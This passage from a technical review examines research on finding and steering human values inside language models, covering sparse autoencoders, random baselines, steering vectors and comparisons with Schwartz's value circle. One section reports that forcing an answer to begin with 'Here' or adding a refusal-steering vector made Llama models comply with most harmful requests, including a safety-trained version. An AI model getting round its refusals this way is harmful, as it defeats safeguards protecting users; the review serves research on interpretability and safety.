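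The models answered questions from ValueBench, a collection of psychological questionnaires, on 17 traits with more than 20 questions each. A typical question was "Should I hang around doing nothing?", and each answer counted as favoring the trait, opposing it or neutral. The models answered in 100 invented roles, each with a name, gender, job and personality type, and once with no role. The 25 features and 101 role settings gave 2,525 sets of scores per model.

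Kang and colleagues then asked which traits influence which. They used the Peter-Clark algorithm, which starts with a link between every pair of traits and removes a link if the two traits become statistically independent once others are held fixed. It then infers the direction of some of the remaining links. In the resulting causal graph, an arrow from empathy to understanding, for example, would mean that changing the model's empathy changes its understanding.

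For comparison, they had GPT-4o draw a graph for the same 17 traits, guided by Schwartz's theory and common sense. They tested both graphs with 25 new roles and new questions. Whenever a trait's score changed, they checked how often the traits downstream of it in the graph also changed, and how often the other traits did.

| Model and method | Graph from the model's answers: downstream traits that changed | Other traits that changed | GPT-4o's graph: downstream traits that changed | Other traits that changed |
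|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, roles | 69% | 56% | 51% | 60% |
| Gemma, dictionary features | 57% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| Llama, roles | 57% | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| Llama, dictionary features | 74% | 46% | 49% | 55% |

The graph from the model's own answers predicted changes better in every row. In GPT-4o's graph, the downstream traits actually changed less often than the others. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' value structures differ from human theories such as Schwartz's, despite training to align them with human values.

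I think this conclusion goes further than the comparison allows.

Schwartz's theory describes which values are compatible and which conflict, but it includes no causal links between them. Only one of the 17 traits, achievement, shares its name with one of his ten values, and the list includes anxiety disorder and social cynicism. The graph that the models failed to match was therefore GPT-4o's guess about how these traits affect one another, and nobody tested whether that guess holds for people. The other graph also had an advantage because it came from data on the same 25 dictionary features used in the test.

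The arrows are uncertain too. The standard Peter-Clark algorithm assumes that no unmeasured cause affects two traits at once, but a role such as "energy manager" or a boosted feature could easily do so. If a feature merely made the model agree more often, it would raise the score of every trait for which "yes" is the higher-scoring answer to most questions, and the algorithm could wrongly link those traits. The test also counted any change in a trait's score, in either direction. With about 20 questions per trait and 30 percent of them in the test, one different answer out of about six was enough to count as a change.

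The steering results are more convincing than the graph. When a feature changed several answers on the same trait, only about one in five of those changes went in the opposite direction from the rest, so the features did more than make the answers random. Features also affected fewer traits than roles did, about four on average, compared with 14.6 for roles in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama. Kang and colleagues take this as evidence of precision, although a weaker intervention would also change fewer traits.

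It is unclear whether any of the 25 features represents a value. The unmodified model computes them, since they are active on "your values", but strong activation is a poor guide to a feature's role, as the example of John's sadness showed. Boosting random directions by the same amount would show how much of the effect is specific to these features. Setting the features to zero would show whether the answers depend on them at their normal strength. The answers are again a model's description of itself, and Huang and colleagues found that such descriptions are only loosely related to what the model chooses.

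### Checks against random baselines

Since nobody knows the true features of a language model, researchers usually judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs activations and how easily its entries can be labelled. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether good scores on these measures mean that an SAE has found the right features. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of SAE on them, each with exactly 3,200 entries.

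When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the SAEs explained about 71 percent of the variance. Yet three of the four SAE types recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, while another type, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 out of 3,200 but still explained about 67 percent of the variance. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when almost all of its directions are wrong.

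They then tested real activations, mainly from Gemma-2-2B, comparing ordinary SAEs with three versions in which part of the network was random. The first had fixed random dictionary directions, and the second had a fixed random encoder. In the third, the directions could be trained, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. To score interpretability, one copy of GPT-4o-mini described a dictionary entry from the texts that activated it most, and another used the description to predict which new texts would activate it. The random versions scored 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at identifying a concept with a single entry, and 0.73 against 0.72 at changing one fact in the model's output without disturbing others.

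One entry from these partly random SAEs was labeled "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". It would have passed for a benevolence feature in many studies. Korznikov and colleagues point out that in a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries, some will match a concept by chance.

These headline figures combine the best result on each test, which makes the random versions look a little better than they are. The version with fixed random directions reached 0.69 at identifying concepts but only about 0.55 at changing facts. The 0.73 came from the version with adjustable directions, which were not very random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

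In the detailed comparisons, ordinary SAEs also did significantly better about two thirds of the time, both at identifying concepts and at changing facts. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method. Their work still means that a good interpretability score is weak evidence for a value feature unless a random baseline scores clearly lower.

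Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers. In the largest model, SAEs for the random and trained versions had similar interpretability scores. The scores fell to near chance only in a control that kept the trained model's weights but gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred. This is probably because a random network preserves much of the structure of its input, so an SAE can still find an entry for the word "generous" that another model can easily describe.

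In the trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few. An entry that responds to both "split it with her" and "I stayed up so he could sleep" is therefore harder to dismiss than one that responds to "kind" and "generous". The gap in scores between trained and random models was larger for the smaller models, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier work that found clear differences between the two, using a one-layer language model and chess models.

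SAEs have also done poorly as practical tools. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) found that they could not compete with simple baselines at detecting concepts or at steering. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results and said that it was giving SAE research a lower priority. In a few earlier case studies, Templeton and colleagues had found that dictionary features succeeded in steering Claude where simple differences between activations mostly failed. But they computed each difference from only one or a few examples, which puts that method at a disadvantage. If a researcher can already name a value and illustrate it with many texts, there is little reason to expect an SAE to steer better than a difference in means. The main advantage of an SAE is that it can suggest features nobody has named.

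### What a missing entry shows

A dictionary may have no entry for benevolence even if the model knows the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60 percent of them in their largest dictionary. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the chance of an entry depended on how often the name occurred in text. The chance was even at a frequency slightly below one over the number of entries in use. The largest dictionary had about 12 million in use, so a concept had an even chance of an entry if its name occurred roughly once in 12 million words or word pieces.

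They add that information without its own entry can still be present as a combination of other entries. For example, an entry for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. Benevolence could similarly appear as a combination of "someone needs help" and "giving something up".

Bayes' rule shows how much a failed search should change our minds. Say that we consider it equally likely at first that the model has a benevolence feature and that it has none, and that the SAE recovers 8 percent of existing features, as in the artificial test. If the feature exists, the search fails 92 percent of the time. If it doesn't exist, the search always fails. The probability of absence after a failed search is

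0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.92) ≈ 0.52.

The failed search raises the probability that the model lacks the feature by only two percentage points, from 50 to 52 percent. The probability would rise to 64 percent with TopK's recovery rate of 43 percent, and to 71 percent with the 60 percent recovery rate for London boroughs. A failed search in a second dictionary would raise the 52 percent to 54 percent if the two dictionaries missed features independently, but they probably miss the same rare ones.

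We can't apply the 8 percent figure directly to a real model, because it averages common features, most of which the SAEs found, with rare ones, most of which they missed. Generosity is a common topic, so its recovery rate could be much higher. If it were 90 percent, a failed search would raise the probability of absence to 91 percent. For a consideration that affects the model's choices only in unusual situations, the rate could be close to zero.

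The artificial activations were also unusually crowded, with 20 features active in 100 dimensions. This makes the typical interference √20/10 ≈ 0.45, about four times as much as in the earlier example with 50 features in 4,096 dimensions. But the artificial features occurred independently and the SAEs had exactly the right number of entries, which should both make the task easier. TopK's recovery rate ranged from 43 to 99.9 percent depending only on how common the features were, and its advantage over the other types disappeared on real activations. Nobody has measured this rate for values in a language model, since that would require knowing the model's true features.

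The calculation also assumes that a search never finds an entry for a feature the model lacks, and the kindness entry from a partly random SAE gives reason to doubt this. If searches for absent features turned up a convincing but false entry 8 percent of the time, a search would be equally likely to fail whether or not the model had the feature. The probability of absence would then stay at 50 percent after a failed search, and finding an entry would not change it either.

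Dormant values are the hardest to find. If benevolence is dormant on all the SAE's training text, the recovery rate is zero, and a failed search doesn't change the probability that the model has this value. This could easily happen with values that a model uses only as an assistant, because researchers often train SAEs on ordinary web text. The training sample for the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs contained no conversations in the format the model uses with its users, although some entries still responded to them.

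An entry that does exist can be far more useful. Suppose it is inactive on the bonus question but active on some other ordinary request, and setting it to zero for that request changes the model's advice. Then, unless absorption explains the inactivity, the representation was dormant on the bonus question rather than absent. The researcher would still have to show that the entry represents benevolence.

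## Locating human values by steering

In steering studies, researchers usually name a value first and then derive a direction for it from examples, which reverses the order of a search with sparse autoencoders.

### Building and adding a value vector

The procedure starts with contrasting texts, some of which express the value while the others do not. The model reads them, and the researchers record its activations at one layer. The value vector *v* is either the difference in means between the two groups or the weights of a classifier that tells them apart. When the model later answers a new question, the researchers replace the activation *h* at that layer with

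*h* + α*v*

at one or more tokens, where α is the strength.

Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as activation addition. They could build a vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". In 2024, Nina Rimsky and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition, which averages the difference over many pairs of answers to the same questions, so that differences specific to one pair mostly cancel out.

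A classifier can give a different direction than a difference in means does. If tone varies widely within both groups of texts, a classifier learns to give it little weight, while a difference in means keeps any difference in average tone. Garg and colleagues distinguish the probe vector from the representation vector. Zhang and colleagues steer with their probes, which is safe only if the two vectors are nearly the same.

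Researchers also have to choose the layer, the tokens and the strength. Abootorabi and colleagues chose the layer where the two groups of texts were easiest to separate, and added the vector at the tokens where the model produces its answer. In one of their models, the benefit peaked at a strength of 15 to 20 and declined at higher strengths. Because researchers tune these settings, a published effect is usually close to the largest they could obtain.

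### What a steered dilemma measures

*Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses dilemmas such as whether Sarah should spend her bonus on a luxurious vacation or save it for her child's future education. If an experimenter adds a hedonism vector while a model answers this question, whether the steering succeeds depends on how the experimenter scores the answer.

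One way to measure how steering changes a choice is to label the options A and B and compare the probabilities of the two letters. If the vacation's score starts one point below the score for saving, the vacation has a probability of 27 percent. Steering that raises its score by 1.5 points increases this to 62 percent and flips the choice. If the vacation starts four points behind, the same steering raises its probability only from 2 to 8 percent. The size of a steering effect therefore depends heavily on how close the decision was before steering.

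Jin and colleagues instead let the model write freely and ask GPT-4o whether the answer leans towards the value. In one of their examples, a user asks whether to choose a secure degree programme or a more innovative one, and the model replies that this is a personal decision and introduces a list of pros and cons. Because such an answer favours neither side, a higher success rate after steering can mean that the model stopped hedging rather than reversed a preference.

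Other studies use questionnaires and compute the expected rating from the probabilities the model assigns to the numbers 1 to 5. A model that puts all its probability on 3 then gets the same score as one that puts half on 1 and half on 5.

None of these scores shows whether hedonism caused the choice, since the vector might also make the model approve of spending in general or prefer whichever option comes first.

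### Removing the topic from the examples

When Jin and colleagues simply asked GPT-4o to write sentences for and against security, those in favor were often about digital or financial security. Only three of the 25 most frequent content words in each group appeared in both, so a classifier could learn the topic instead of the value.

Their method, ConVA, pairs the texts more closely. GPT-4o writes 100 texts in which people act on the value, then rewrites each one so that the person does the opposite, keeping the grammar and situation the same as far as possible. For the value of security, 17 of the 25 most frequent words appeared in both groups. The words that differed included "safe" and "secure" in one group and "freely" and "unpredictability" in the other. Three people checked 200 of the texts and judged 95 to 99 percent of them suitable.

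Pairing the texts removes much of the difference in topic, but the classifier can still learn the vocabulary of security. The texts may also differ in attitude, because the instructions asked for positive texts to end with the value leading to a satisfying result and negative texts to express resistance to it. All ten value vectors could therefore share a component for approval.

The classifier gives the probability that an activation comes from a text that expresses the value. It computes the score *w* · *h* + *b* and converts it to a probability in the standard way. The value vector is *w* divided by its length, and the strength is the smallest push that raises the probability to a chosen threshold *P*₀:

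α = (logit(*P*₀) − *w* · *h* − *b*) / |*w*|,

where logit(*P*₀) is the score that corresponds to the probability *P*₀.

In the toy model with the benevolence direction (0.6, 0.8), let *w* = (1.2, 1.6) and *b* = −2. The activation (2, −1) has a score of −1.2, which corresponds to a probability of 23 percent. To reach 90 percent, ConVA adds 1.7 units of the direction. The activation becomes (3.02, 0.36), so "share" leads "keep" by 0.36, and the probability of "share" rises from 27 to 59 percent.

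ConVA applies such pushes at every token and in every layer where the classifier is accurate, except the last five. Three human judges found that 79 to 87 percent of Llama-2-7b-chat's answers favoured the value under ConVA, compared with 47 to 52 percent under contrastive activation addition and 30 to 43 percent with an instruction to hold the value. ConVA did about as well even when the prompt told the model to play someone who violates the value. The vectors can evidently override the context, but they could do so even if the unmodified model didn't hold the value.

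Steering the model on every question cut its average accuracy in four subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 48 to 27 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Jin and colleagues therefore add a gate, a separate classifier that switches the steering on only for questions related to values, and this restored accuracy to 46 percent. A model with a dormant value would have to detect by itself when the value matters. Because ConVA's gate does this from outside the model, ConVA's success is no evidence that the model could do it.

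The researchers also decoded each vector into the words it would make more likely. The achievement vector gave "perseverance", and the conformity vector gave "compliance". The benevolence vector gave "volunteers", along with programming terms such as ".UIManager", and the power vector gave "politician" but also "however". These vectors come from layer 31 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the last five layers, which ConVA does not steer, so they are not the vectors that changed the answers.

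### Whole vectors and dictionary features

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used a control closer to morality. They collected about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each of five moral foundations, and as many in which someone merely breaks a social convention. To find the dictionary features behind a foundation, they subtracted the average activation on the convention texts from the average on the moral ones. The difference should contain little of the general idea of breaking a rule. The scenarios had similar lengths, and the moral ones were not consistently more negative in sentiment.

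The study tested seven base models and the matching instruct models, and used Reddit posts labelled by people to check the vectors on ordinary language. In all 35 combinations of a base model and a moral foundation, the best layer separated moral from control texts, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, a moral text outscores a control text about 55 to 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The directions carry information about moral content, but they would make poor detectors. The results also depend heavily on the layer. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the median moral text scored below the median control text in a third of the layers, averaged over the foundations.

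Yu and colleagues used a moral foundations questionnaire to test how steering affected the models' answers. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, ratings for the steered foundation rose and fell almost in proportion to the steering strength. Each of these trends is based on only seven points and comes from the layer that responded best, so the regularity is partly a result of selection.

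In four models, they also steered with dictionary features, adding together the ten feature directions closest to each foundation's vector. The sum had a stronger effect than the whole vector in 17 of 20 cases. This is surprising because simple baselines steered better than sparse autoencoders in *AxBench*.

A likely reason is that much of a difference-in-means vector has no effect on the ratings. If 0.4 of a vector's length lies along a direction that affects the ratings, a vector of the same length with 0.8 along that direction will have twice the effect. Part of the gain could also come from the choice of layer, since each method used its own best layer.

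The researchers chose the ten features for their closeness to the vector, so some agreement between the two was inevitable. Among 131,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the ten closest to a given vector would each have a cosine of about 0.06 with it, and their sum would have a cosine of about 0.2. If only the vector's own direction mattered, a random dictionary would produce about a fifth of the vector's effect. The real dictionaries mostly produced more than the vector's full effect, so they contribute more than chance resemblance. They also split foundations into narrower concepts. Care, for example, included separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress.

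The vectors also changed the models' answers to other questionnaires. Steering towards loyalty, authority and sanctity shifted the models' political self-descriptions towards conservatism, as moral psychology predicts. But people who defend authority tend to write as conservatives, and a model that had learned this association would shift in the same way whether or not it had a political leaning.

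### From abstract descriptions to concrete choices

Zhang and colleagues built their directions only from passages that discuss a value in the abstract, then used them to steer models responding to concrete stories. In one story, a foreign friend at dinner brings up a conflict between the two friends' countries. The unsteered Llama3-8B chose to discuss both perspectives. With the patriotism direction at a strength of 4, it chose to guide the conversation towards common ground and the good sides of its own nation. Across six models and ten values, steering shifted both such choices and judgments of whether a story was related to the value.

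This result goes further than recognition, because a direction learned from general statements about patriotism also affects a choice in a story that need not mention patriotism. The later layers therefore respond to the direction in a relevant way. The judgments about stories are weaker evidence. In one story, a scientist persists out of ego, "not by courage". When the researchers added the courage direction, Qwen3-8B labeled the story as related to courage, and its output gave the story's mention of the word as the reason. A vector that only made the concept more prominent would be enough to produce this answer.

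Steering had no visible effect on the same kind of judgment about abstract passages. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as "stable anchors". A simpler explanation is that the model was already nearly certain about the abstract passages, whereas they had removed the concrete stories about which it was nearly certain. They mention a similar possibility.

Another of their examples shows how unreliable a choice between letters can be as a measure of a model's answer. Someone who is already full is offered a free dessert and can accept it (A) or decline it (B). The unsteered Llama3-8B answered "A" but followed the letter with the text of B, politely declining. With the satiety direction subtracted, it answered "B" and then argued for accepting. The letters alone would suggest that steering moved the model from accepting to declining, but its written answers changed in the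 opposite direction.

### Twenty vectors on Schwartz's circle

Abootorabi and colleagues compared twenty value vectors with Schwartz's circle to check that the vectors were more than shortcuts to the right answers. On this circle, the predicted similarity of two values *k* steps apart is cos(18° × *k*).

Each of their 26,428 examples contains a question, an answer that fits a value and an answer meant to be neutral about it. Nearly all come from a collection of arguments that crowdworkers had labelled with values. The researchers turned each argument's conclusion into a question and used its premise as the answer that fits the value. A language model wrote the other answer, for example by disputing the facts or pointing to side effects.

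They used 200 examples for each steering method and value, most to derive the vector and the rest to test it. They measured the average change the method made to the activations, subtracted the average of all twenty vectors, and compared the cosines between the 190 pairs of vectors with the predictions. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B. The last column shows, in percentage points, how much more often the steered base model picked the answer that fits the value.

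| Method | Rank correlation with theory, base model | Base model, mostly fewer values per example | Instruct model | Gain in accuracy, base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, no steering | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.13 | – |
| Sparse activation steering | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 9.4 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 9.7 |
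| OPT, optimised on output | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
| BiPO, optimised on output | 0.12 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 8.9 |
| COLD-Steer, optimised on output | 0.03 | 0.06 | −0.06 | 5.5 |

Sparse activation steering takes the difference between the two kinds of answer in a sparse autoencoder's features. SphericalSteer rotates the activation towards the value without changing its length, and ODESteer moves it along a curved path.

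OPT and BiPO steered the base Qwen model about as well as the other methods. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, the three optimised methods gained only 6 to 8 points, while sparse, contrastive and spherical steering gained 18 to 20. The optimised methods' poor match with the circle is not very surprising, because their training does not favour vectors that resemble those of related values.

The gap between steering vectors and raw activations may also be smaller than it looks. In the raw activations, the average cosine similarity was only 0.0009 higher for pairs of related values than for pairs of opposing values. This suggests that the researchers did not subtract the average activation from this baseline. Without that step, all the cosines would be close to 1.

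Subtracting the average can reveal that two vectors that looked similar are opposed. If two opposing values have the vectors *c* + *a* and *c* − *a*, where the shared part *c* has length 1 and *a* has length 0.5 and is at right angles to it, their cosine is 0.6. Once *c* is removed, it is −1. Jin and colleagues also compared their value vectors, and found that related values had similar vectors, but so did some opposing ones, such as security and self-direction. They concluded that language models contain value conflicts that differ from those of humans. A shared component such as approval would produce the same pattern and may explain their finding, as they describe no step that removes it.

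The match with the circle improved with model size. For contrastive activation addition, the correlation rose from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 0.46 in the 9B model, and from 0.13 to 0.41 across three sizes of Gemma-3. Small differences between models deserve caution, though, because Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.37 in the comparison of models and 0.50 in the comparison of methods.

Every method scored lower on the instruct version of Qwen3.5-9B, but this was the only instruct model tested, and results from one model family may not carry over to others. Yu and colleagues found that moral vectors steered the instruct versions of four Qwen models two to four times less strongly than the base versions, but steered the instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B more strongly than the base versions.

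### How strong is the match?

Abootorabi and colleagues report a p-value below 10⁻¹³ for the correlation of 0.51. They report only the standard test, which treats the 190 pairs as independent observations. But the pairs come from only twenty vectors, and each vector belongs to 19 pairs, so a single unusual vector changes 19 similarities at once. A permutation test would avoid this problem by shuffling the names of the values many times and counting how often the shuffled circle matches as well as the real one.

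The correction could be large. If the model's vectors formed a perfect circle, but in an order unrelated to Schwartz's, a rough calculation suggests that a correlation of 0.5 would occur by chance in about one shuffle in 10,000. Chance would still be an unlikely explanation, but the printed p-value would greatly overstate how unlikely. Repeating the analysis gave similar correlations of 0.45 on new examples and 0.44 after a model had paraphrased all the texts.

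A more serious concern is that the examples themselves may produce the circle. The crowdworkers could give an argument several values, and 9,324 arguments yielded about 25,500 examples, or 2.7 per argument. To see the effect, let the model represent benevolence as *b* and universalism as *u*, two vectors of length 1 at right angles. If a quarter of the examples for each value also express the other, the averages are *b* + 0.25*u* and *u* + 0.25*b*. Their cosine is

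(2 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.25²) ≈ 0.47,

even though the model's own representations have a cosine of zero. If people who appeal to one value tend to appeal to its neighbours as well, this effect alone would push the vectors towards Schwartz's arrangement.

To check this, Abootorabi and colleagues built a second set that used single-label examples wherever possible. The correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for sparse activation steering on Qwen, and from 0.50 to 0.43 for contrastive activation addition on Llama-3.1-8B. They note that the raw activations also matched less well on the new set, so part of the drop may come from the change of examples. But only about half of the new set had a single label, so overlap could still account for some of the remaining match. A further check would be to count how often the crowdworkers gave each pair of values to the same argument, and test whether the circle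 still predicts the vectors' similarities after controlling for these counts.

### Steering one value and testing the others

Angles between vectors matter in practice only if they predict the effects of steering. Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each value and measured how much more or less often the model picked the fitting answer for the other 19, which gave 380 effects per method. Some vectors have strong effects in general and some values are easy to improve, so they subtracted the average effect for each steered value and for each tested value. The remaining effects should be positive for neighbours on the circle and negative for opposites.

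They averaged the remaining effects at each distance around the circle and calculated how steadily these averages declined with distance, where 1 is a perfect decline and 0 is none. On Qwen, the activation-based methods scored between 0.33 and 0.83 and the optimised ones between 0.08 and 0.20. On Llama, the activation-based methods scored between 0.43 and 0.99, but the optimised ones scored below zero, so their vectors tended to strengthen opposing values more than neighbouring ones.

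This helps predict the side effects of steering, but it provides little independent support for the circle, because two vectors that point in similar directions will tend to have similar effects on any question. The test questions also come from the same labelled arguments, so an answer that counts as benevolent may express universalism too.

Across seven methods and two models, the match with the circle correlated at 0.84 with the main measure of transfer, while the simple gain in accuracy on the steered value correlated at 0.78. With only 14 data points, that difference is negligible. The difference was larger, 0.18, on a second measure based on Schwartz's groups of values.

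### Knowing how values relate and holding them

The comparison with the circle could not distinguish the values a model holds from knowledge of how values relate to each other. Someone who cares only about power can still know that benevolence and universalism are close and that both conflict with power, and a model can learn the same from text. The comparison scales every vector to the same length, so it ignores how strongly a value affects the model's choices, and it doesn't involve the model's unsteered choices. Two models with identical value vectors would have the same correlation with Schwartz's theory even if one told the user to share the bonus and the other told the user to keep it.

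The models' knowledge of human values explains the other results at least as well as values of their own would. Larger models matched the circle better, as we would expect if they had learned more about people. The base model also matched it better than the instruct model, although there is less reason to think a base model has priorities of its own, since it continues a selfish character's speech as readily as a generous one's. The vectors came from arguments written by people or by another model. Han and colleagues found that the directions for prompted and unprompted values overlap only in part, so vectors from such examples may not capture what guides the model's own choices.

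One could test the simpler explanation by running the same analysis on a text encoder, a network that turns sentences into vectors but does not give advice. If its vectors matched the circle about as well as Qwen's, knowledge of how people write about values would be enough to explain the result.

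## What success or failure in steering proves

A language model gives advice, so an experimenter can try to steer its choices, whereas a text encoder makes no choices to steer. When an added vector changes the language model's choices, the later layers evidently respond to that vector, but it may well not be the model's own representation of the value. The model may also well have the value even if no vector changes its choices.

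### Many vectors with the same effect

For a small push, a model's output changes almost in proportion to the push. Let *J*, the Jacobian, be the matrix of these proportions, with a row for each output score and a column for each dimension of the activation. Adding a vector *v* then changes the scores by approximately *Jv*. If *n* is a vector for which *Jn* = 0, then

*J*(*v* + *n*) = *Jv* + *Jn* = *Jv*,

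so *v* + *n* works as well as *v*.

Suppose a model has three dimensions and one score, "share" minus "keep", with *J* = (1, 0, 0). The vectors *v* = (2, 0, 0) and *v* + *n* = (2, 5, −3) both raise the score by 2, although the cosine between them is only 0.32. An experimenter who sees only the answers can't tell which vector the model itself uses, if either.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes this argument in general form. Its proof treats *n* as having no effect on any prompt, but *J* differs from prompt to prompt. If a second prompt has *J* = (1, 1, 0), the same *n* raises its score by 5. With enough prompts, and a score for every token in the vocabulary, the zero vector may be the only one that has no effect on any prompt.

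But real steering studies measure much less than that. Suppose a study measures one score on each of 100 test questions. This puts 100 conditions on *n*, and in 4,096 dimensions at least 3,996 independent directions satisfy all of them, so the argument holds for tests of ordinary size.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They added a random vector at right angles to each steering vector and had classifiers score the answers to 100 new prompts. On average, the extra vector changed the scores by 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Effects below 0.2 are usually considered negligible. Vectors extracted by two methods also had similar effects, even though the cosine similarity between them ranged from −0.54 to 0.32.

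These results are weaker than they look. The random vectors had length 1, but the formula for the steering vectors does not scale them to any fixed length. If a steering vector has length 5, adding a vector of length 1 at right angles to it gives a vector with a cosine of 0.98 to the original, so similar behaviour is to be expected. Two vectors can also get similar scores because neither has much effect on the model's behaviour.

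In an appendix, Venkatesh and Kurapath made the added vector as long as the steering vector and measured the scores of all possible next tokens. The addition moved these scores 85 to 105 percent as far as the steering vector had in Qwen, and 54 to 84 percent as far in Llama. So most random directions do affect the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that the addition still had less effect than replacing the steering vector with a random one, with a ratio between the two effects of 0.47 to 0.73. But replacing a vector with an unrelated one of equal length makes a change √2 times as long as adding the unrelated one does. If every direction had the same effect, the ratio would therefore be 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, and Qwen's five ratios are close to that, between 0.67 and 0.73.

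They conclude that behaviour alone does not show what a steering vector represents, though steering still works for changing behaviour. The algebra supports this conclusion better than their experiments do. The conclusion also fits the earlier finding that vectors optimised on the output steer well without matching the circle of values.

### States that no prompt produces

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a prompt can almost never produce the same internal state as steering. Successful steering therefore does not by itself show that the value was dormant in the model and that some ordinary input would bring it out.

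The proof builds on earlier work by Nikolaou and colleagues, who showed that different prompts almost never produce the same activation. Because a vocabulary is finite, the possible prompts are countable. Each one yields a single point in a continuous space, so together the points have no volume. If an experimenter shifts one of them by a steering vector, the probability that it lands exactly on another is zero.

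The result assumes that the functions inside the model equal their Taylor series, as the common GELU function does, and that training began from random weights and took a finite number of steps. It then covers both random vectors and differences in means computed from at least two texts per group. An experimenter could choose a vector that reproduces another prompt's activation exactly, but the two runs would almost surely differ again at the next token.

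Mishra and colleagues steered three small models with vectors for refusal and for an "evil" persona. They ran an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token at each position. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but found no match for the steered ones, even at the first token. The nearest match was usually the original token, so steering had moved the activations away from those of the original prompt without making them match those of another prompt.

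The theorem concerns exact equality, which limits what it can show about dormancy. It would hold even for a push of a billionth of a unit, which is far too small to change any answer. Mishra and colleagues don't establish how close a prompt can bring a model to a steered state, and their proof doesn't cover models that store numbers at reduced precision.

An ordinary request can show that a value was dormant without exactly reproducing the steered activation. Suppose benevolence affects the answer whenever the activation's component along the benevolence direction exceeds 0.5, and steering raises that component to 3. If an unsteered request about a colleague in urgent need also raises it to 3 and changes the advice in the same way, the value was dormant. The two activations can differ in thousands of other dimensions because the requests are about different things.

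In another experiment, Mishra and colleagues placed up to 64 examples of harmful questions and compliant answers before a harmful request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct often complied, much as it did under steering, but its activations were further from the steered ones than they were with no examples. Mishra and colleagues infer that the two methods work differently inside the model. The same consideration applies to this inference, because long prompts change activations in many ways unrelated to refusal. The total distance would therefore grow even if the examples moved the activations along the refusal direction exactly as steering does.

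A third experiment shows why successful steering is poor evidence of dormancy. Llama-3-8B-Instruct normally complied with 4 percent of harmful requests. It complied with 93 percent when the researchers forced its answer to begin with the word "Here", and with 99 percent under steering. A version with additional safety training complied with none when its answer had to begin with "Here", but with 91 percent under steering. Steering had similar results on both models, but only the first complied without it. Some other prompt might have worked on the second model, but we can't tell from the steering result.

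### Looking for the concept inside a vector

If a steering vector's effect on behaviour doesn't show what the vector represents, researchers can try to break the vector down into dictionary features and look for the concept among them. Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* (ICML 2026) turns this into a statistical test. If a vector encodes a concept, that concept's dictionary feature should appear among the vector's top 20 features more often than by chance.

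The test covered 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. The matching feature appeared in at most 0.4 percent of cases, which was not significantly above chance for any combination of method and layer. Twenty features picked at random from a dictionary of 16,000 would include a given one 0.125 percent of the time. Some vectors seemed to align with features in the dictionary, but mainly those for formatting and syntax. The vectors that Shukla trained using gradients had the largest effects on behaviour and were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts.

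A recovery rate this low could also mean that the dictionary is unsuited to the task. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, had already shown that SAEs describe steering vectors inaccurately. They built a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, then passed it and a vector of zeros through an SAE's encoder. The two vectors shared four of their five strongest features, at almost the same strengths. The most active feature had an activation of 95 for the corrigibility vector and 89 for the zero vector.

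This happens because activations contain a large component that is present whatever the text, and the encoder learns biases that cancel it. Subtraction has already removed this component from a difference in means, so the biases have nothing to cancel and activate features by themselves. Making the vector longer doesn't restore the missing component.

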